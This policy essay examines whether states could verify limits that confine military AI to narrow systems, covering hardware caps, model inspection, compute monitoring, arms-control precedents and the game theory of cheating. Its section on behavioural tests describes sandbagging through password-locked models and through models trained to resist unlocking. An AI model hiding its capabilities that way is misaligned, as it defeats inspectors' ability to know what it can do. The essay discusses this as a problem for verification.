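Codebreaking is a better candidate for a sudden, secret advantage. It may need only a mathematical discovery, which a team could make inside a data centre with little visible from outside. Pruet and colleagues recall that British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, which now secures online communication, and kept it secret for years. In 1994 Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could break much of this encryption. The US standards agency began looking for replacements about two decades later. A state that had stored a rival's encrypted messages could read many of them once it could break the encryption.

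Reading a rival's messages could reveal patrol routes and war plans, but it wouldn't destroy any weapons. Some messages would also stay secret, because no mathematical discovery can break encryption that uses a random key as long as the message and uses it only once. Codebreaking would therefore be most dangerous when combined with weapons that could quickly exploit what it revealed.

General AI could matter most by making several breakthroughs arrive together. Suppose disarming a large nuclear power takes three discoveries, one each to counter submarines, mobile launchers and bombers, and each has a 10% chance of happening in a given decade. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1%. Suppose instead that all three require powerful general AI, which has a 20% chance of arriving that decade and would give each discovery an independent 50% chance. Each discovery still has a 10%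 chance overall, but the chance of all three is 2.5%, or 25 times as high.

These probabilities are invented, and the three weapons needed to exploit the discoveries would still take years to build. But the pattern is plausible if general models keep improving at many tasks at once. General AI could also help the defender discover new decoys, codes and hiding places. A state that gave up general AI would have to rely more on measures that don't need AI, such as spreading its weapons across more submarines, trucks and bombers before a rival learned to find any of them.

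## Checking that a military system lacks general capabilities

A state that gave up general military AI would want evidence that its rivals had done the same. An inspector would have to establish that a fielded system, such as a missile or a headquarters server, contained only narrow AI, and that it stayed narrow after the next software update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an Oxford University research group, says an ideal check would show that a state is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. For a weapon, those secrets include which targets it recognises and what would fool it.

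*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one is much harder. Inspectors can examine every missile a state declares and still not know about others in an undeclared warehouse. They therefore combine close checks of declared sites with satellite images and intelligence about everything else.

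### Limits on memory and computing power

The simplest check is whether the hardware could run a general model at all. A computer has to store a model's parameters, the numbers the model learned in training. With N parameters of b bits each, they take up

N × b / 8 bytes

| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image detector | 25 million | 8 | 25 MB |
| Large image detector | 100 million | 8 | 100 MB |
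| Small language model | 1 billion | 4 | 500 MB |
| Medium language model | 7 billion | 4 | 3.5 GB |

A cap of 400 MB on a munition's memory would leave room for the large detector, its operating software and some video frames. It would exclude the 7-billion-parameter language model even if engineers compressed it to one bit per parameter (875 MB). Language models with a few hundred million parameters would still fit. They are weak today, but if they improved, negotiators would have to lower the cap.

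The cap has to cover storage as well as working memory, because a computer can read a model from storage piece by piece. An ordinary language model uses all its parameters for every token it writes, so reading 3.5 GB of parameters at 500 MB per second would take seven seconds per token. A munition could write only two tokens in the last 15 seconds of flight, but a planning staff that left the computer running for eight hours would get about 4,000 tokens, or several pages of text.

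A limit on computing speed works less well, because a limit low enough to stop the 7-billion-parameter language model would also stop an image detector. The detector uses each parameter many times on a single picture, so it can be small and still need a fast chip. If it needs 150 billion operations per frame and processes 20 frames a second, its chip must perform 3 trillion operations a second. The language model needs about 14 billion operations per token, so the same chip could in principle generate more than 200 tokens a second.

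Memory caps also fail in a headquarters. A separate 100 MB detector for each of the Maven Smart System's 150 or more data sources would need at least 15 GB, enough for four copies of the 7-billion-parameter model. The same servers also have to hold maps, databases and video, so an inspector who found 100 GB of memory there would learn almost nothing about whether the system included a general model.

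Inspectors could open a random sample of munitions. If 1% of a stock of 10,000 drones had extra memory, opening 300 would give them about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the inspectors would also see the drones' electronics, and the owner could add memory to the unopened drones after they left.

### Bombers that had to look different

Arms-control treaties have relied on hardware differences before. Under the 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, a heavy bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles generally counted as eight or ten warheads, while other nuclear-armed heavy bombers counted as one. Each side therefore had to make the two kinds distinguishable and show the differences to the other's inspectors. The 1979 SALT II treaty had used the same approach, and to comply with it, the US Air Force added curved fairings that Soviet satellites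 could see where the wings of its missile-carrying B-52Gs met the fuselage.

Some later changes also limited what an aircraft could do. When the United States converted its B-1 bombers to carry only conventional weapons, technicians welded metal sleeves into attachment points for cruise-missile pylons and removed cable connectors that nuclear weapons needed.

A small memory chip soldered to a munition's circuit board would be more like the welded sleeve than the fairing, because it would limit what the weapon could do and a software update could not reverse that limit. But a satellite cannot see a memory chip, and there are far more drones to inspect than bombers.

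### Inspecting models and their connections

If the hardware could hold a general model, the inspector has to look at the software. Anyone with access to the model file can easily count its parameters. The architecture, or how the layers fit together, offers more clues. A detector usually ends in layers that produce box positions and a score for each of perhaps 100 labels, while a language model produces a score for each of tens of thousands of tokens.

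These clues are weaker than they look. Detectors and language models now often use the same design, the transformer, and a developer could split a language model across several files. A composite system may also do a wide range of tasks even if every model in it is narrow. Few states would hand over the file, because an enemy with a copy of a detector could test decoys on it until one fooled it.

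Input and output channels are easier to inspect without seeing the model. A missile that takes in camera images and sends out only steering commands can't draft a campaign plan, whatever software it contains. Harack and colleagues discuss a related check in which a neutral inspector examines the hardware to confirm that AI cannot access certain functions, such as firing. They doubt that states would agree to this, since the inspection would probably reveal other facts about the weapon. Checking channels achieves little in a headquarters, because staff there need to type questions and read answers.

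A narrow device can also gain general abilities through a radio link to a general model running elsewhere. A 200-word order is about 1,200 bytes, which a 4-megabit-per-second video link carries in under three milliseconds. If the link is encrypted, an inspector can't tell the order from the video. Inspectors could require that a munition have no radio, but a remotely piloted drone needs one. Jamming would limit this kind of cheating near the front.

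### Why tests cannot prove that a skill is absent

In a behavioural test, an inspector asks a system to do things it should be unable to do. If a supposed image detector can summarise a report, the inspector has found a violation. If it produces nonsense, it may lack the skill, or the inspector may have asked in the wrong way.

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability through better instructions, tools, extra computing or further training. It can change test results a great deal. Research in 2025 and 2026 found that training on a few worked examples can bring out skills that don't appear under ordinary questioning. A failed test therefore shows only that the model failed with the level of elicitation used.

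A state could also make its model fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. One method is to train a "password-locked" model that performs badly unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. If the phrase is eight random characters, each a digit or an upper- or lowercase letter, there are about 218 trillion possibilities. An inspector who tried 1,000 a second would need almost 7,000 years to try them all. After seeing the model fail a thousand tests, the inspector could infer that it rarely succeeds on similar prompts, but not how it performs with the password.

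Further training can sometimes unlock a password-locked model without the password. Recent attempts to detect sandbagging from a model's answers or internal activity have had mixed results, so further training is probably the inspector's best option, though it may not stay effective. Harack and colleagues describe early work on models that resist further training, which developers want as a protection against misuse. The same technique could prevent inspectors from unlocking a model.

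The inspector also needs permission to train a copy of the model, which a weapons developer would have good reason to refuse. Even if the developer agrees, a finding that the model lacks general capabilities applies only to the copy the inspector received.

### Fingerprints, updates and sealed boxes

A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file, can show whether a weapon contains the model that inspectors tested. Changing a single parameter of the model changes the code, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the code. In attestation, a chip reports the fingerprint of the software it is running and signs the report with a secret key stored in the hardware. If the fingerprint matches, inspectors know that the chip is running the tested model without having to see the file, provided that the chip reports correctly and nobody has hidden a second chip nearby.

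Ordinary signed software gives less assurance, because a signature shows only that the owner approved a program, and an owner that wanted to cheat would approve the forbidden program too. To prevent this, the rival state or a neutral body would have to control one of the signing keys.

A state could pass an inspection and load a different model the next day, which Harack and colleagues call the "software update problem". They consider three remedies, and all depend on speculative hardware:

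- The device reports the fingerprint of whichever model it has loaded.
- The chip runs only models for which it has a licence.
- The device is tied permanently to one encrypted model, which prevents cheating by update but also prevents every legitimate update.

Inspecting each update would slow an army down. The software-only fix in the earlier drone example took half a week and kept the drone working 92% of the time. Waiting two more weeks for an inspection would lower that to 71%, so an army at war would be tempted to skip the inspection.

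Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar conflict between proof and secrecy. The radiation from a warhead can help confirm that it is genuine, but a detailed measurement would also reveal its design. Since the 1990s, researchers in several countries, including the United States, Russia, Britain and Norway, have worked on information barriers. Inside a sealed device, a detector measures the radiation and a simple computer compares the result with an agreed threshold or a reference warhead. The inspector sees only a green or red light. The owner needs to be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector that nobody has rigged it to show green.

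AI inspectors could copy this arrangement by running agreed tests on a model inside a sealed computer that reports only a pass or fail, which would protect the model's secrets well. But the warhead detector checks for something that should be present, such as plutonium. The AI test would have to check that certain skills are absent, and a password-locked model could pass it by hiding them.

### Monitoring training and data centres

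Inspectors could instead look for the computing power that general models need. The figures below assume that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, that the detector trains on a million images 100 times each, and that the language model trains on 2 trillion tokens.

| Job | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Train the image detector | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 31 hours on one chip |
| Train the 7-billion-parameter language model | 8.4 × 10²² | 2.4 days on 1,000 chips |
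| Adapt that language model with 10 million tokens of military text | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ | 18 minutes on one chip |

Training the language model takes almost 1,900 times as many operations as training the detector, and the most capable models need far more. A monitor that could account for a country's large data centres would therefore have a good chance of noticing a new general model. But an army can instead download an open model and adapt it, and the monitor would have almost no chance of noticing 18 minutes of adaptation.

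Harack and colleagues propose a way to check computing without exposing it.

1. The data centre produces cryptographic commitments, which are fingerprints of the code and data it uses. Either security features in the AI chips or separate devices on the network can create them.
2. The inspectors choose which computations to examine only after they have the commitments, so the state cannot prepare clean records for the chosen ones.
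3. The state brings the real code and data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and inspected. The commitments show whether it has altered anything.
4. Agreed programs check the records against the rules, and only the result leaves the building.

A military could delay the third step until the information was less sensitive, or put its computers in monitored containers at secret locations. Harack and colleagues also note that the supply of chips is finite, so the more chips a state accounts for, the fewer it can use in secret. However, the best consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable as specialized AI chips, so a treaty that ignored them would leave a large gap.

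Data-centre rules alone would not be enough to limit armed forces to narrow AI, because civilian companies could still legally train and run general models. The monitor would also have to find out who was using those models. This might be hard to tell from the queries, since a logistics officer and a supermarket manager might ask nearly the same question about delivery routes.

### The arms-control dead zone

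*Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 article by Vaynman and Volpe, explains why some technologies are much harder to limit than others. Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, and the article describes this dual use by two properties.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on physical appearance, on whether the two kinds of product are developed differently, on where and how their owners deploy them, and on how quickly one can be converted into the other. When distinguishability is low, states need more intrusive inspections to detect cheating.

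Integration is how widely a technology is used across armed forces and the economy. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to be highly integrated. Inspectors of a highly integrated technology may learn more about things outside the treaty, such as the weak points of other weapons or a company's trade secrets.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Best prospects, as with long-range ballistic missiles | Agreements need intrusive inspections, as with nuclear fuel production |
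| Many uses | Agreements rely on intelligence or restricted inspections, as with warships and aircraft | "Dead zone", as with cyber weapons and modern drones |

Vaynman and Volpe applied this scheme to 24 military technologies. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections, because battleships had large guns and heavy armour that spies could recognise. Nuclear fuel plants look the same whether they serve a power station or a bomb, so the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty needed inspectors inside them. States could accept this because inspectors in a nuclear plant learn little about tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 about spying on their nuclear industry, but not about wider military secrets.

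The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons in the 1970s and 1980s are an example of the dead zone. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Inspections might have settled such disputes, but by then satellites supported much of the American military and economy, and a 1984 Reagan administration report warned that inspecting them could disclose too much.

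Other causes were often present too, and Vaynman and Volpe don't claim that technology alone decides whether states agree. An article in War on the Rocks applies their theory to biotechnology, where the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. It adds that disputes over export controls and biodefence also helped to prevent an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The classifications also rest on the judgement of Vaynman and Volpe, who devised the theory.

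Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI may differ only in code that an inspector can't see from outside, and because both armed forces and companies use AI for almost everything. In their chapter for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, they therefore reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants. They expect that checks on general models would require states to disclose algorithms, training data and how they plan to use the models.

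The theory still helps here, although it deals with distinguishing military from civilian AI, and a narrow-only limit requires distinguishing narrow from general AI. A munition with 400 MB of memory is fairly easy to tell apart from a computer that runs a large language model, and an inspector who opens it learns mainly about that munition. A headquarters server looks the same with or without a language model, and inspecting it could reveal information about the whole force. On this reading, a rule for small munitions could escape the dead zone, but a rule for headquarters could not.

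### A cartel that marks military AI

Vaynman and Volpe think limits on AI itself will fail, so they propose using policy to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar with rockets, though for other reasons. By the 1970s their military missiles stood in underground silos at remote sites, while civilian space rockets launched from above ground.

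For AI, they suggest a cartel, a small group of leading states and companies that would set common standards and enforce them on others. Military systems might have to carry a digital watermark, run on special chips or separate networks, and show their reasoning in a form people can follow. Members would audit one another's systems, and other countries would have to adopt the standards to receive advanced military AI.

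Companies would need a reason to join. Vaynman and Volpe give three, each with a precedent:

- Buyers may pay more for certified products, as they do for wood from well-managed forests.
- Staying out may cost more than joining. The US chemical industry faced losses of up to $600 million a year if it was excluded from markets regulated by the Chemical Weapons Convention.
- Governments may provide services that companies can't, such as the customs checks behind the Kimberley Process for diamonds.

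The cartel would give an inspector limited help. A watermark identifies a system as military but does not show whether it is narrow. A state that wanted to hide a general agent could also leave the watermark off and call the agent civilian. Special chips would be more useful, especially if they had too little memory to run a large model, because a state would then need visibly different hardware to cheat.

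Vaynman and Volpe also say the proposal requires that the first state to reach AGI gain no massive advantage it could use to eliminate its rivals, that cheating bring no large or lasting benefit, and that the rules not expose companies' private information. If Aschenbrenner is right about how large an advantage a few months' lead could bring, the first condition fails.

### How ready the methods are

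Harack and colleagues are more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe about inspecting data centres, mainly because they expect new tools to protect secrets during an inspection. Harack (2026) makes the same case in *AI Verification*. Both sides could be right, since states have usually refused to expose widely used technology to conventional inspectors, and nobody has yet shown at full scale that the new tools would persuade them to accept inspection.

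The Oxford team rates how well states could verify several kinds of agreement, both with what existed in 2025 and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared AI project | Yes | Yes |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detect AI emergencies in data centres and respond | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

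The team made these expert judgements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers could train large models across many small data centres. Separate network monitoring devices might take only months to develop and install, while new security features inside AI chips would take years to reach enough of the world's chips. The low rating for weapons reflects politics as well as technology, since states guard the details of weapons more closely than those of most computing.

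*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study from RAND and other institutions, describes six largely independent layers of verification that states could eventually use. If each layer misses half of all violations, six independent layers together miss fewer than 2%, but six that share a weakness could still miss half. The study covers large-scale AI development and deployment, so these layers would do little to reveal a small language model on a single vehicle.

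MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of an earlier paper by its researchers Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart covers methods for checking where AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do. According to Harack and colleagues, the original paper estimates that restricting how chips are connected could make forbidden work about 100 times as expensive. Such restrictions reveal little about what a state is computing, but they target large models and would also slow permitted work.

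Interviews and whistleblower protections could be in place sooner than any of the new hardware. Harack and colleagues consider people too unreliable for an agreement to depend on them alone. But a technician who had installed a language model on a headquarters server supposedly limited to narrow AI could report a violation that a memory cap or a behavioural test would miss.

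## Why states would accept or refuse narrow-only limits

A narrow-only limit needs more inspection when a state could gain more by cheating. A larger military advantage from general AI would make the limit more important, but also more tempting to break.

### When cheating pays

Suppose a state gains g if it cheats and nobody notices, loses c if inspectors catch it, and gets nothing extra if it complies. If the chance of detection is p, cheating brings an average of

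(1 − p)g − pc

The state has no reason to cheat once p reaches

g / (g + c)

If the gain from a violation (g) is 10 and the penalty (c) is 5, inspectors have to catch 67% of violations. If general AI becomes more powerful and g rises to 100, they have to catch 95%. Raising the penalty to 50 would bring the figure back to 67%, so penalties have to grow with the gain to keep the required detection rate from rising. This is hard to arrange because a state with a decisive military lead could ignore most sanctions.

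The formula also assumes that a cheater loses its gain when it is detected. If inspectors discover an agent only after it has broken into a rival's networks, the cheater might keep its gain of 10 and incur a penalty of 5, in which case even certain detection would not deter it.

A cheater also risks losing control of its own system. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council in September 2025 that scientists still don't know how to design AI that will always follow instructions, according to the UN's account of the meeting. If a state has a chance r of losing control and would suffer harm L, its gain from undetected cheating falls to

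(1 − r)g − rL

The table uses a g of 100, an L of 300 and a c of 5.

| Chance of losing control | Gain from undetected cheating | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 95% |
| 10% | 60 | 92% |
| 20% | 20 | 80% |
| 25% | 0 | None |

At a 25% risk, the state has no reason to cheat even if nobody is checking. But leaders act on the risk they believe in, and each government may trust its own engineers more than its rival's. Leaders may also ignore harm to other countries.

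### Reasons to sign

Narrow systems such as terminal guidance, image detectors and weapon-assignment software would stay legal for states that sign. This should appeal most to states that are already good at making them.

The limit would also hold back a rival with better general AI. Pruet and colleagues consider a scenario in which important abilities turn out to need far more computing than anyone has invested in so far. Only the United States and perhaps China could then develop them, and other countries might face "military irrelevancy" without some international agreement. By accepting the limit, those other countries would give up abilities they could not have developed anyway.

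Fear of losing control could be the most durable reason for accepting narrow-only limits, because it applies to both sides. Saving money is a weaker reason, because civilian investors pay for most general AI and armed forces would save little by giving it up.

### Reasons to refuse

A state may refuse to sign even if it has no intention of cheating. Suppose that a limit everyone obeys would leave it better off by b, but that it would lose d if its rival cheated undetected. Signing is worthwhile only if the chance of such cheating is below

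b / (b + d)

If b and d are both 10, the state can tolerate a chance of up to 50%. If general AI is decisive and d is 100, it can tolerate only 9%.

Civilian models make this worse. In the earlier example, adapting an open language model to military text took 18 minutes on one chip. A country with a large AI industry could leave the agreement and run general models in its headquarters within weeks, though training staff would take longer. A country without such an industry would depend on open models, which may be months behind the best, and on whatever chips it could buy.

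India would probably object to a narrow-only limit if the leading AI powers enforced it by restricting chips. In the Security Council in November 2026, its ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, warned that technological change must not deepen existing inequalities, and in a post he criticised countries that use export controls and licensing for "strategic one-upmanship" (ETV Bharat, *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts*, 2026). Smaller states may also need general models more than large ones do, because their defence ministries have fewer planners and programmers.

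### Leaders, followers and states without nuclear weapons

The state that leads in general AI would give up the most, but it also has the largest civilian industry to rely on. It would probably accept a limit on fielded systems more readily than one on development. A follower would prefer a limit on development, because a limit on fielded systems alone would let the leader's laboratories extend their lead.

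China might not want narrow-only limits either. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who contributed a chapter to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Beijing could choose to be a "fast follower". It would let American companies reach AGI first, steal the results through espionage and count on putting them to better use. A government that expected to use AGI more effectively than its rival would have little reason to ban it from its own forces.

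Fearon argues that nuclear weapons limit what a rival's AI can achieve, but this does not protect a country without them unless a nuclear ally is willing to take risks on its behalf. Such a country has more to gain than a nuclear power from a limit that works, and more to lose if a neighbour cheats. Ukraine's position suggests that such a country might accept limits. It has no nuclear weapons and a large AI drone industry, yet it was among the countries that supported or were open to a binding treaty on autonomous weapons in November 2026, according to LB.ua. A narrow-only limit would restrict Ukraine less than that treaty might, because its drones could keep their guidance software.

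### Preventive attack

A follower that cannot get a limit might try to stop the leader by force. Mueller uses "preventive attack" to mean using armed force, cyberattacks or similar means to weaken a rival before an expected conflict. Targets could include data centres, chip factories, power lines and researchers.

Pruet and colleagues compare two cases in which one country is permanently behind. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, the weaker country loses by attacking and can accept the result of waiting. If AI abruptly gives the leader a decisive advantage, waiting may leave the weaker country worse off than a war would. Uncertainty about whether such an advantage is imminent can by itself make preventive war attractive.

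The choice can be put in numbers. Suppose an attack would cost the follower K, has a chance s of stopping the leader, and would spare the follower a loss of D if the leader was about to gain a decisive advantage. Attacking makes sense when the follower puts the chance of that advantage above

K / (sD)

When K is 20, s is 50% and D is 100, the threshold is 40%. Each of the three strategies Mueller describes for preventing attacks can raise this threshold.

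- Protect and preempt. Hardening, hiding and duplicating data centres lowers s. Halving it would raise the threshold to 80%. The defender has to pay in advance, and the attacker can choose whatever remains unprotected. Preempting means striking the rival's means of attack first, which could start the war it was supposed to prevent.
- Threaten and respond. The prospect of retaliation raises K, provided the follower believes the threat and expects the victim to find out who was responsible. Destroying a data centre in return for a data centre may not be enough, because a country that is losing the race might gladly trade its weaker AI industry for its rival's stronger one.
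- Reassure and reward. Shared technology, or evidence that the leader doesn't intend to dominate, lowers D. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war because its leaders found the alternative intolerable.

The strategies can conflict, because a country cannot make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure its rival. Mueller also warns leading countries not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI, since an insecure rival acts on what it believes AGI can do. He acknowledges that companies seeking investment have strong incentives to exaggerate.

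A narrow-only limit meant as reassurance would do little to reassure a state that trails in AI if it covered only fielded systems, because that state also fears what the leader's laboratories will produce next year.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, treats the threat of preventive attack as a possible source of stability. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this idea "mutual assured AI malfunction" and model it on nuclear deterrence. As Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) summarise it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, any state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI would face preventive sabotage by its rivals.

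Sabotage could also be the penalty for breaking a narrow-only limit. If g is 100 in the first formula and sabotage raised c from 5 to 50, inspectors would need to catch 67% of violations instead of 95%.

False alarms are a serious problem for a plan to enforce narrow-only limits by sabotaging suspected cheaters. Suppose 5% of states are cheating, and an intelligence service detects 90% of cheaters but also wrongly accuses 10% of compliant states. Only about 32% of its accusations would be correct, so a government that sabotaged every accused state would sabotage about two compliant states for each cheater.

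The rival also has to notice the threat in time. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, sets out arguments on both sides. If AI takes months or years to go from advanced to overwhelmingly powerful, China would probably have time to notice and respond, but a sudden breakthrough in algorithms could take it by surprise. A rival also has less reason to risk sabotage if even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence.

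Mueller doubts that the United States could easily make itself vulnerable enough to reassure a rival, since its AI industry is large, privately owned and has many duplicate parts. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) first models the race between the United States and China as a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Both players choose sabotage, even though cooperation would produce the most economic growth. Real governments deal with each other for decades, so they have more reason to cooperate than players who meet once.

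Some of the alternatives would make threats of sabotage less effective. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that rivals would see little to gain from attacking it or threatening to. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* would combine resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. A narrow-only limit fits Mazarr's approach better, because it would restrain both sides without requiring either to stay vulnerable to attack.

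### What participants chose in RAND's exercises

RAND has used role-playing exercises to study how American officials might respond to an AI crisis. In each two-hour exercise, 10 to 16 people usually play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. They receive a briefing, discuss their options, and then learn how the crisis has developed. RAND reports hundreds of these exercises on its *"Day After" AGI Games* page.

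In the Two Moonshots scenario, which RAND ran six times, American intelligence reports that China has started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. A US company then claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that participants who gave less weight to threats to humanity recommended countering China's progress or speeding up America's, while those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the lead over China to reach an understanding with it. Participants who thought that the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage also favoured a more aggressive response.

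This split fits the compliance model, in which the size of the advantage and the risk of losing control have opposite effects on whether a state complies. It also suggests that a government could change its position on a limit when its advisers change, even if the technology stays the same.

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times. It begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants' preferred response depended on who they thought was responsible. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed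 a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. They considered it very difficult to do both.

Cooperation after an accident therefore depends on finding out quickly that it was an accident. Participants also identified steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

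The exercises are better evidence of what people worry about than of what governments would do. In the four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts. All of them played the American side and responded to a crisis rather than negotiating a treaty. In a separate AI strategy game, some teams do represent governments such as China's. Its developers found that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

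### Why earlier limits held or failed

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3. The United States had the industry to outbuild both, but it agreed to a limit because Congress was reluctant to pay for more ships. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide. Some countries cheated, including Italy, which built cruisers over the 10,000-ton limit, but cheating brought too little advantage to destroy the system. The limits ended because Japan no longer accepted its smaller share. It gave notice in 1934, and the treaties expired two years later.

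The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons without providing for inspections. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because they added little to its nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979, anthrax accidentally released from a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the Americans were cheating too. A low chance of detection and deep distrust were enough to defeat the ban, even though one superpower had decided it could easily do without the weapons.

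The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, also signed in 1972, limited American and Soviet missile defences for 30 years. An attacker could overwhelm such defences by building more warheads, often at lower cost, so neither side gained much from cheating. Satellites could also see the large radars a national defence needed. The United States spotted an illegal Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989. The treaty ended in 2002 when the United States withdrew, arguing that it needed defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran.

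How long a violation takes helps explain the difference between missile defence and biological weapons. If monitors have a 50% chance each year of detecting a forbidden project, they have a 97% chance of detecting one that takes five years but only a 29% chance of detecting one that takes six months.

A rule that limited the memory of small munitions would partly resemble the naval and ABM treaties, because a state would have to fit different hardware to thousands of weapons to break it on a large scale. A ban on language models in headquarters would be closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, because a few people could break it quickly in a building that looked the same afterwards. Neither kind of rule would last if a major power decided it was better off without one, as Japan did in 1934 and the United States did in 2001.

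### Where governments stand

The main international talks on military AI take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that covers weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so one country can block a new rule. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. A group of government experts now has two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A month earlier,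 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate one. Some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to try a separate process that doesn't need everyone's consent, according to the Greek site InfoCom. Such a process could produce a stronger treaty, but the countries whose weapons matter most might not join.

States support broad principles more readily. The REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which began in The Hague in 2023, have produced non-binding declarations. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the 2024 Seoul declaration, but China did not.

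The United States and China have also begun to talk directly. Axios reported that after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Mueller had recommended such talks as a modest way to make the status quo more acceptable to both countries. An incident channel doesn't limit what either country may build, but it could help in a crisis like RAND's Robot Insurgency, when each government needs to know whether the other is responsible.

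The Security Council debated technology and conflict on 24 November. Latvia, which chaired the debate, had said beforehand that the Council did not intend to write global AI rules and would leave that to the General Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. Secretary-General António Guterres called for direct communication channels to prevent miscalculation and said that the countries with the most AI capability bear the most responsibility, according to the Iranian outlet Javan Online. Vietnam asked for meaningful human control over AI tied to the use of force, in a statement carried by VietnamPlus (*Vietnam ready to join UN member states in responsible use*, 2026).

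Most of these discussions concern autonomy, while a narrow-only limit concerns generality, so the two approaches would treat the same systems differently. The Geneva talks cover weapons that can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, and not all of these use AI, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

| System | Within the scope of the Geneva talks | Under a narrow-only limit |
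|---|---|---|
| Drone that uses a small image model to choose and attack a vehicle | Yes | Allowed |
| Mine that explodes when its sensors detect a ship, without AI | Possibly, depending on the definition | Allowed |
| Agent that drafts a campaign plan for officers to approve | No | Forbidden |
| Agent that chooses targets and orders strikes itself | Yes | Forbidden |

A country could therefore support a ban on autonomous weapons and still want general agents for its headquarters. Another could accept a narrow-only limit because the limit would still allow its autonomous drones. In the Security Council debate, Saudi Arabia's representative, Fares Al-Otaibi, called for clear disclosure of what AI systems can do and where their limits lie, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia calls for continued human oversight over AI advances at UN*. Such disclosure would help with either kind of rule. States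 would need an agreed way to describe those abilities before they could draw a line between narrow and general systems.
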